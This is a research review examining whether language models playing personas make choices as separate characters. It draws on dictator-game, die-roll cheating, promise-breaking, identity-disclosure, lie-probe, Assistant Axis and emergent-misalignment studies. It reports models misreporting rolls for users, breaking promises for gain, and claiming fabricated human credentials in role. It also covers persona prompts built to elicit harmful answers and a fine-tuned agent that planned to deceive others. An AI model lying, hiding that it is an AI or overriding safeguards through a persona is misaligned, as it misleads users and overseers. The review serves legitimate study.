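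A suitable experiment would start with a human study that recorded how much each participant gave. The same model would then divide $10 with no role, as an AI assistant and as each of those participants, with several paraphrases of every prompt. In one version of the assistant prompt, any money the assistant keeps should pay for something its task needs, since keeping it otherwise serves no purpose. The experiment should also vary the cost of giving. If every dollar given becomes $4 for the recipient, someone who wants both players to end up with the same amount should give $2, which leaves each with $8. If every dollar becomes 25 cents, they should give $8. A model that has only learned to answer "half" would give $5 in both cases.

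A lower average gift under the participant frame could mean that a different giver had answered, or that the Assistant had guessed people are less generous and reduced every gift. A human-like spread of gifts is better evidence of a different giver, but the spread to expect depends on how specific the description is. Gifts should vary between runs of a prompt about "a nurse" but stay fairly steady when the prompt gives one person's full life story.

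The strictest test is whether a model playing a particular participant gives the same amount as that participant did. Suppose that 56 of 100 participants gave half of $10 and 44 gave nothing. A model that gives $2.80 as each participant matches the average but gets every individual gift wrong. A model that gives half in a random 56% of runs matches both the average and the spread, but it would match the participant it is playing only about 51% of the time (0.56² + 0.44²). A model that did much better than 51%, without having seen the gifts, would be distinguishing between the participants it plays.

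## Cheating and lying in the model's own name and in an assigned role

Cheating is harder to elicit from a language model than giving. In the dictator game, the model gives by naming an amount. To cheat on a die roll, a player needs a true result to misreport and someone who will pay based on the report. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) describe the task as a conflict between being honest and making money, but a model cannot earn money.

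If the die roll is in the prompt, whoever wrote the prompt knows it, so a false report misleads nobody. If the model makes up the roll, there is no true result for it to misreport unless it writes the roll down first. Too many sixes may only mean that the model tends to write "six". The remaining options are to ask the model what it would report, or to give it a task in which it can report something false to someone who relies on the report.

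Suppose Maria rolls a two and a six pays best. If the model is asked what Maria will report and answers "six", it is predicting that she will lie, and it may well be right. If the prompt says "You are Maria", a model that gives the same answer is playing a liar. The model itself lies only if it knows the roll and reports a six to someone who doesn't know it and will act on the number. Models will play such people: the characters in Zhang and colleagues' stories acted wrongly in 80% of the cases where their persona called for it.

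No die-roll, coin-flip or tax experiment seems to put the same question to a model in several frames. Studies of cheating and lying each cover one or two frames, and between them they measure three different things.

### Reporting die rolls for a user

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf. Some asked for honest reports, some for a little cheating and some for as much cheating as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, and later tested three more models. The human agents and the models nearly always followed requests for honesty. When asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many human agents reported honestly instead, even though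 they stood to earn more by complying.

In a second version, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings for tax, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating, compared with about 95% in the dice task. The human agents complied with between 25% and 40% across the two tasks. The lower rate for taxes suggests that the models' compliance depended partly on what the false report was about, though the tasks differ in several ways besides the loss to a charity.

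In this assistant frame, the user gives the instruction and receives the gain. A compliance rate of 98% could mean that the models have no scruples about false reports, or that they do what users ask. They are just as reliably honest when asked to be, which fits the second reading at least as well. The researchers suggest that a person who cheats on someone else's behalf bears a moral burden that a machine doesn't. To find out whether a model cheats of its own accord, the user would have to give it the rolls and the payment rule and say only "Please report these."

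The models had the true rolls available when they made these false reports, so the reports come closer to lying than anything Maria says in a role. They mislead whoever pays, not the user, who asked for them.

The wording of the requests doesn't explain the difference in compliance between people and models. The researchers also gave people the instructions written for models, and models the instructions written for people, without telling them. The models still complied, and many people still refused.

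Other wording did affect cheating. The researchers tried three warnings against dishonesty, each placed either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. The most general one, which ChatGPT had condensed from the developers' own ethics statements, said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. It had a negligible to moderate effect on cheating, according to Scientific American. The most effective was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Position therefore matters for honesty as well, and a role in the system prompt may have less influence than the same role in the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped complying under all six combinations of warning and position, while the newer models were harder to deter. All four models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

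People's honesty also depended on how they delegated the task. In the first two experiments, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated to a simple program, about 75% were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. The human honesty rate to compare with a model's therefore ranges from about 15% to about 95%, depending on the method.

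### Breaking a promise in a game

In games with announcements, a model can deceive without being told to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), groups of three to five agents publicly announce an action and then choose one. Before the model chooses, the prompt restates its announcement and gives the number of other agents who announced the same action. The study found that frontier models readily break their promises when it benefits them. It distinguishes broken promises that raise the model's payoff without harming the group from "selfish" ones that leave the group worse off.

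The system prompt tells the model to "maximize your outcome", so the model follows instructions when it breaks a promise that would worsen its outcome, although nobody tells it to lie. A broken promise is also not always a lie. A model may announce an action it plans to take, then change its plan after learning what the others have announced. Asking it privately for its plan before the announcement would distinguish such changes from lies. The rates also come from a majority vote over five runs per scenario, which exaggerates a model's consistency. If a model broke its promise in 20% of runs of every scenario, the reported rate would be only about 6%.

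*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares about 18,700 declarations of intent with the actions that followed, in games where agents compete for resources and can attack one another. When the prompt permitted lying, the agents mainly bluffed more, or announced one target and attacked another. They almost never promised peace and then attacked. They may have been reluctant to betray, or betrayal may have been a poor move in that game. A bluff that the rules allow is also a legitimate move, as in poker, so the game without that permission is better evidence of lying. Even there, the model has a small role as "an agent in a strategic game".

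### A surgeon who never went to medical school

The closest available test of whether a model stays honest in an assigned role concerns what it says about itself. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open models four questions about their expertise, beginning with "How did you acquire your knowledge?" None of the questions was directly about whether the model was an AI. A truthful answer would mention training on text, while an answer in character as a doctor would mention medical school. Each model answered the four questions 50 times under each of six system prompts. Another model then judged whether each reply acknowledged being an AI, directly or indirectly.

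| System prompt | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The self and assistant frames gave almost identical results, while the professional roles reduced disclosure to 36.2% on average. Every model disclosed less often in the professional roles, so random sensitivity to wording can hardly explain the drop. The differences between professions are less certain because each profession had only one prompt, and the prompts differed in other details. The neurosurgeon prompt described someone renowned with 25 years of experience, while the financial adviser prompt mentioned only hundreds of clients.

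Models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of replies to the first question, so the average for the other three questions must have been about 31%. Those questions were about how the model reasons, what its limits are and how it can justify its own reliability, which may be harder to answer as a surgeon. They also came later in the conversation, so the order could be the cause. A reply counted as disclosure even if it went on to describe a surgical career, so some of the 24% may have been quite misleading too.

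Diep then changed the neurosurgeon prompt in three ways, in a separate run with the same models and questions.

| Change to the prompt | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" added | 26.2% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" added | 66.6% |

Disclosure fell by about 10 points when the prompt included the word "roleplaying", even though the word might be expected to remind the model that it is not really a surgeon. The model may be treating the role as an agreed performance and keeping it up more firmly once the prompt says so. The drop would be harder to explain if "You are a neurosurgeon" had produced a separate speaker that didn't know it was an AI. However, the change is modest and comes from a single pair of wordings.

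The general appeal to honesty had little effect, like the general warning in the die-roll study. A likely reason is that the model can obey it in character, since an honest neurosurgeon would say that she went to medical school. The last sentence makes this harder because it hints that the speaker is really something else, so it is as much an instruction to disclose as permission to do so. It raised disclosure by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, but the change ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of almost 90.

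These results are evidence that the model is not disposed to be honest under every framing, at least about itself. They fit an Assistant that can drop the role but usually doesn't unless prompted to. The character view can also explain them, if the prompt's last sentence makes the Assistant more likely to be the one speaking.

Whether the surgeon's story is a lie depends partly on who reads it. The person who wrote the system prompt knows that it is fiction. A patient using a medical chatbot may never see that prompt, and would trust the advice more because of the residency. Diep calls such stories "credential fabrication" and doesn't attribute any intent to deceive. The experiment involved no patients, so it shows models playing a role, but the same behavior would mislead people if a company deployed the prompt.

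### Lying in character inside the network

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model playing a deceptive character may have no deceptive intent for a detector to find, just as an actor says false things on stage without trying to fool anyone. If so, the network's internal activity might differ between lying in role and ordinary lying, even when the words are the same.

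*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether a role also changes what the network treats as true, which would make the character's false statements sincere mistakes. It used historical personas and statements that people of their era believed. It measured whether the role moved those statements towards "true" with linear probes, which were trained to tell true statements from false ones by the network's activity. Prompts reliably produced the persona's opinions but did not substantially change the network's representation of truth. A model that plays a medieval astronomer and says the Earth is at the centre of the universe therefore still seems to represent that statement as false.

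*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts the astronomer's statement as a lie because it contradicts what the default Assistant believes. The paper uses this definition for safety, since a user receives the same false content whatever produced it. Earlier lie-detecting probes failed on falsehoods told in a role, but a new probe separated true from false statements made in a role. As with the historical personas, information about truth is still present when the model plays a role, though in a form that the earlier probes missed. The new probe's success doesn't show an intent to deceive, and under the distinction between playing and lying, most of these statements would count as playing.

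Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play a set of deceptive roles and a set of honest ones, averaged the network's activity for each set, and took the difference as a "persona direction". They then used it to score lies and honest answers that the same model had given in other settings, such as an insider-trading scenario. On average over five datasets, a random lie scored higher than a random honest answer 90% of the time with the persona direction, compared with 78% for a probe trained on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions and 50% for guessing.

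So playing a liar has something in common with lying, but what they share may not be deception. With one dataset excluded, a direction made from flattering and unflattering roles, none of them deceptive, did slightly better than the one made from liars (0.94 against 0.92). Both directions could be detecting a manner of speaking.

The dataset left aside is the most informative because it allows a comparison of lies and honest denials that have the same wording. In it, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, sometimes honestly and sometimes despite having shown elsewhere that it knows. The researchers selected replies with the same wording, such as "I do not know the answer." They also built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table shows how well each direction separated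 lies from honest denials, and the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With the words held fixed, the persona direction clearly beat the random ones only in Mistral. Overall, lying in character doesn't look the same inside these networks as lying about a known fact, and much of the apparent resemblance on this kind of lie came from the wording of denials. The knowledge direction did better in three of the four models, but narrowly in Qwen, and the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even the knowledge direction may partly reflect the topic, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. This difference in topic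 is presumably also why random directions score so far above 0.5.

The knowledge result bears on Marks and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob, in which a model denies knowing about the 2024 Olympics by switching to Bob, a character who really doesn't know about them. Something in Llama and Mistral still seems to distinguish known answers from unknown ones while the model denies knowing them. That would mean Bob's ignorance doesn't extend to the whole network, though he could still lack access to what the network has stored.

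The researchers also added the persona direction to Llama's internal activations while it answered 27 role-play scenarios that gave it an embarrassing fact and a reason to hide it. Average disclosure, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The answers also took on the style of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have reduced disclosure by changing the model's style. Since the model was already playing a part, this shows that adding the direction can make it play a more secretive one. A single AI model labeled the answers without being told which ones had the direction added.

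### Hypothetical cheating and conduct

A hypothetical answer is closer to actual conduct in reporting tasks than in most moral choices. A model that gives a false number, such as "six", in a hypothetical task has already written a false report, whereas saying it would rescue a drowning stranger involves no rescue. The remaining difference between the hypothetical report and a real one is whether somebody relies on the number and whether the model has reason to think so.

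Even so, a model's answer in one frame is a poor predictor of its honesty in another. In Diep's study, nearly perfect disclosure with no assigned role did little to predict whether the same models would disclose as surgeons, and some models' disclosure rates were 55 to 69 percentage points higher as financial advisers than as neurosurgeons. Contreras found almost no correlation between what models said about their own habits and what people saw them do. A model's statement that it would never misreport a die roll is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when a user asks for sixes.

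Answers given as Maria are no better as evidence about people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and the models' answers then diverged from human ones, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychological experiments. The paper recommends checking models against human responses in every new application. If a model playing Maria cheats in 20% of runs, that rate might be a good prediction of how often people cheat, but only a die-roll experiment with human participants can show whether it is.

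A better experiment would have a software tool roll the die and show the result only to the model, which then fills in a form that triggers a payment. The money could go to the model's own budget for the task, to a user, or to Maria, with the model playing her. No prompt would mention cheating. One can then compute how much of the possible gain the model took:

share taken = (average report − average roll) / (6 − average roll)

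With rolls averaging 3.5 and reports averaging 4.5, the share is 40%. Half the prompts would say that the payments are hypothetical and half that they are real, as in FeldmanHall and colleagues' comparison. Afterwards, someone outside the game who needs the true number would ask the model what the die had shown. Suppose the die showed a two and the model, as Maria, reported a six. If it now answers "two", it was playing a part, although the false report still earned the payment. If it still answers "six", the role no longer explains the falsehood.

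## What training and the network's internals show about characters

The amounts a model gives as an assistant and as Maria, a nurse, don't show whether two characters made the choices or the Assistant made both, guessing what a nurse would give. Researchers can look for the difference inside the network, or train the model further and see which of its other choices change.

As a network reads and writes, each layer represents every piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The difference between two average lists gives a direction in that space, like the persona direction built from honest and deceptive roles. A point's projection is how far it lies along the direction. Steering, which the altruism study used to change gifts, means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while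 the model writes. The prompt stays the same, so rewording cannot explain the effects of steering.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, collected activations for 275 roles, from consultants and gamers to ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts. Under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A judge model labelled how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers dropped answers that did not take it on and averaged the activations over the rest to get a role vector. They also collected 1,200 default answers, with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". Then

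Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

where the role vectors come only from answers that fully took on the role.

Any two averages differ, so the existence of this axis proves little. A better test is to find the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the default answers. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the evaluator end. In the middle layer, the direction's cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some answers in this analysis took on a role while still claiming to be an AI, which may explain part of the pattern.

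Lu and colleagues tested the axis's effect by steering the models in 50 roles near its Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified as an AI. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With this steering, Gemma tended to invent non-human identities, and Llama invented human and non-human ones about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

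A nurse is probably a role of this kind, which fits the modest version of the single-disposition view. The steering result also fits the character view, because other speakers were available and changing one quantity elicited them. But a model can claim a different identity without choosing differently, so one that claims to come from São Paulo might still split $10 evenly.

Harmful requests come closer to moral choice. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign a persona likely to comply and then ask for something harmful. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when similar questions came without the persona. Steering the models towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common, usually without making them refuse. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended vandalism before steering and boycotts after it. Because the prompts were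 designed to break the models' safeguards, we can't infer from these rates how much an ordinary persona changes a model's answers.

A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the projection drops below a floor:

new activation = old activation + (floor − projection) × axis

With a floor of 5 and a projection of 2, capping adds 3 units. If the projection is 6, capping changes nothing. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without hurting their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

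A character's behavior depends on the content of the role as well as its distance from the Assistant, as the character view predicts. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than an angel. Across all the roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

Models also moved along the axis without an assigned role. Coding conversations kept them near the Assistant, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved them away. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in position. Two prompts in the self frame may therefore bring out somewhat different speakers if one describes a friend in distress and the other describes money to be divided.

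Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant, the models more often continued "My job is to" with supportive work, such as therapy, and less often with a religious purpose. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a usable direction for "evil" in OLMo-3 7B after only 12.6 billion tokens of pre-training. Both results support the claim that post-training builds on characters the network already has, but they don't show whether a chat model can still make choices as one of those other characters.

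### Assistant features in assigned roles

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, as the altruism study did, to examine individual features in Gemma-3-4B. The model replied to emotional messages as itself or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion. To learn what a feature does, they steered it up and down and had another model describe how the text changed.

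Features that add the Assistant's habits, such as offering help, were active in an average of 82% of the default samples and 57% of the persona samples. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. Another, which introduces the idea of being an AI, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona.

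In stories, almost all of these features were active in at most 2.2% of samples. If the janitor were as separate from the Assistant as a character in a story, we would expect these features to be just as rare for him. Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of the Assistant and add to it, which is good support for the modest single-disposition view. They checked the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

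But the contrast with stories could have other causes. The model has someone to comfort when it replies to an upset user, but not when it writes a story. The AI-identity feature was also the only feature whose rate in stories wasn't low, so its presence in a persona is weaker evidence of a shared core than it seems from the 98.9% figure. Each persona came from a system prompt of the form "You are X", and a long life story might leave less of the Assistant in place.

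The same study has evidence for the character view. One feature was active in 7.7% of default samples but in 91% to 100% of persona samples and in every story the user had asked for. With this feature and a similar one active, the model wrote as the character, but when the researchers suppressed both, the text read like the Assistant describing or portraying a character. If this applies to Maria, the Assistant is doing more than reporting its guess about a nurse. The personas also diverged in later layers. Of the features the researchers kept, the Assistant and all four personas shared 24 at the early layer and only 9 at the latest layer studied.

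Characters can share a feature and still make different choices. Even with the validation feature fully active, Maria could comfort the stranger and still keep the $10. The same is true of the preference signal in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. The researchers also applied the Assistant's probe to replies that carried out harmful or harmless tasks. The harmless replies scored 4.52 higher on average under the default Assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A probe fitted to a separate text-reading model did not show this reversal, so it probably reflects the persona's preferences and not just the words in the conversation.

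An experimenter could test whether the Assistant's features affect giving by suppressing them while the model divides money as Maria. If her gift moved from half towards what nurses give, the core she shares with the Assistant would have been influencing her choice, but not if only her tone changed.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Training a chat model to write code with security holes can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, this training changes the character the chat model plays, because writing insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. If so, asking the original model to play a malicious character might produce similar moral answers.

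Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave four models the 30-item moral questionnaire from Costa's earlier study. With no role assigned, the original models rated harm and fairness above authority and purity. After training on insecure code, the lower scores rose and the ratings became more even in three of the four models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all five areas highly, Qwen3 showed the same tendency less strongly, and Qwen3.5 still rated purity lower.

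The researchers then had the original versions of the first three models play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. Playing these characters lowered the scores for harm and fairness, which had stayed high after the training. None of the eight characters reproduced the trained profile.

Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct, an effect they call persona-model collapse. To support this, they had the models answer as 100 ordinary personas. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers before the training and 73% after it. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question as the same persona. Robustness, which measures this consistency, fell by an average of 75% across the four models.

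Much of this comes from fine-tuning itself. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48% and reduced average robustness by 60%. Insecure code still had a larger effect in every model. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test.

They also recorded Qwen3's activations for 1,000 persona prompts and measured how many directions the differences between personas occupied. The measure is the participation ratio:

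(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

with one variance for each independent direction. Two directions with equal variance give 2. If their variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. In the last layer, training on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. With one training run for each kind of code, this is modest evidence of collapse.

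Another limitation of the comparison with toxic characters is that all eight are openly cruel. A programmer who hides security holes is deceitful, and a deceitful character might well claim to care deeply about harm, fairness and everything else on the questionnaire. The result is therefore evidence that the training did not select one of these eight characters, but weaker evidence against selection in general. It provides no evidence either way on whether the Assistant still chooses when the model plays Maria.

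### Training on first-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each copy of a model on reactions based on a single belief about oneself, such as being worthless or worthy. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

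The effect also appeared in the trust game. In all five sets of trained models, copies trained on "worthless" sent a smaller share than copies trained on "worthy", by 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points, or 24 to 36 cents out of $10. The researchers had expected the largest effect from "unlovable" and "lovable", but copies trained on "unlovable" sent anywhere from 3.8 points less to 0.1 points more than copies trained on "lovable". A generally gloomier outlook could explain these results as well as a specific belief does.

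The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift on the questionnaire was 44% to 88% as large as with the training prompt. The shift therefore carried over to other roles, as the single-disposition view would predict, though it was weaker in them.

Wu and colleagues also varied whose reactions the training text contained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record. Since the thought record was also in the first person, grammatical person does not explain the larger effect of the model's own replies. In each format, the models' judgments about themselves, about Sam and about a stranger called Jordan changed by similar amounts,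 which suggests that answers in the self and observer frames have some shared basis.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's beliefs about other people by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI. Each copy's training set had over 12,000 documents, such as news articles and policy briefs. The sets of documents described matching tasks, but in one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

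The models then played a trust game with $10, in which the amount sent tripled. Each model received a record of ten earlier exchanges. In some versions, a random device determined how much was returned, but the rest of the money still went to a person.

| Who decides the return | Earlier returns | Sent by model trained on helpful users | Sent by model trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
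| A person | Generous | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| An AI-assistant user | Generous | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The model trained on exploitative users sent $7.19 when a device with a poor record controlled the return, so it was not stingy in general. It sent less to people, and least to AI users. A similar model based on OLMo also sent less to a person with an exploitative record ($1.50) than to a device with the same record ($3.50). But the OLMo model trained on helpful users sent the device even more ($6.50), so the reversal in the last row of the table did not recur.

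These transfers could have changed without any change in values, because someone who expects nothing back has less reason to send money. But the training also affected the model's own conduct. In a simulated fishery, one agent trained on exploitative users joined four ordinary agents. In all 15 runs, it privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. After it had promised a limit, it exceeded that limit in 82% of the months.

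Kumar and colleagues tested whether a change of persona explained the transfers. All their trained models had moved away from the original along the Assistant Axis, and the one trained on exploitative users had moved furthest. But capping that movement barely changed how much the models sent. Steering along a direction built from roles and traits changed the amount by at most $0.09. The gap in trust therefore did not depend much on the known persona directions, though some other representation of character might still explain it.

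The result supports neither the character view nor the single-disposition view over the other, because an Assistant that expects people to be crooks could count as a new character or as the old one with a new belief. It also points to a possible confound in framing experiments, since a prompt can change who the recipient seems to be as well as who is giving. After the same generous record, the distrustful model sent an AI user about half of what it sent a person. Calling the recipient "the user" in the assistant frame and "another volunteer" in the participant frame could therefore produce a gap that has nothing to do with the giver's character.

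### Whether a prompt can reproduce the effects of training

If prompts and training select from the same set of characters, describing a character in the prompt should have much the same effect as training the model to be it. Wu and colleagues compared the two on four behaviours in four models. Their prompts gave the belief as a statement, a persona description or a description with examples. At least one prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 cases, and both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B. In that model, training on "incapable" instead of "capable" raised the probability of answering "I don't know" by 15.8 points, while the most effective prompt raised it by 2.2.

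But similar behaviour can have different causes. After training, the belief still predicted which questionnaire replies the models favoured, even after the researchers controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text. When the belief came from a persona description, the same control reduced its effect from 0.28 to 0.02. The prompted models may have been choosing replies that sounded like the persona, while the trained ones had learned something more general.

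*Personality Vector* (2025) compared the activations of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one prompted to have a personality and the other trained to have it. On a personality questionnaire, their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.90 throughout the network. That is compatible with a shared set of characters, but two copies of a model reading the same question would have similar activations anyway.

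Prompts reproduced most of the effects of training on a simple belief, but none of the eight toxic characters reproduced the effect of insecure code. Prompting and training probably produce overlapping sets of characters, and training can also change the network in ways that no short description captures. The comparison remains open for money, because Wu and colleagues did not test the trust game with prompts.
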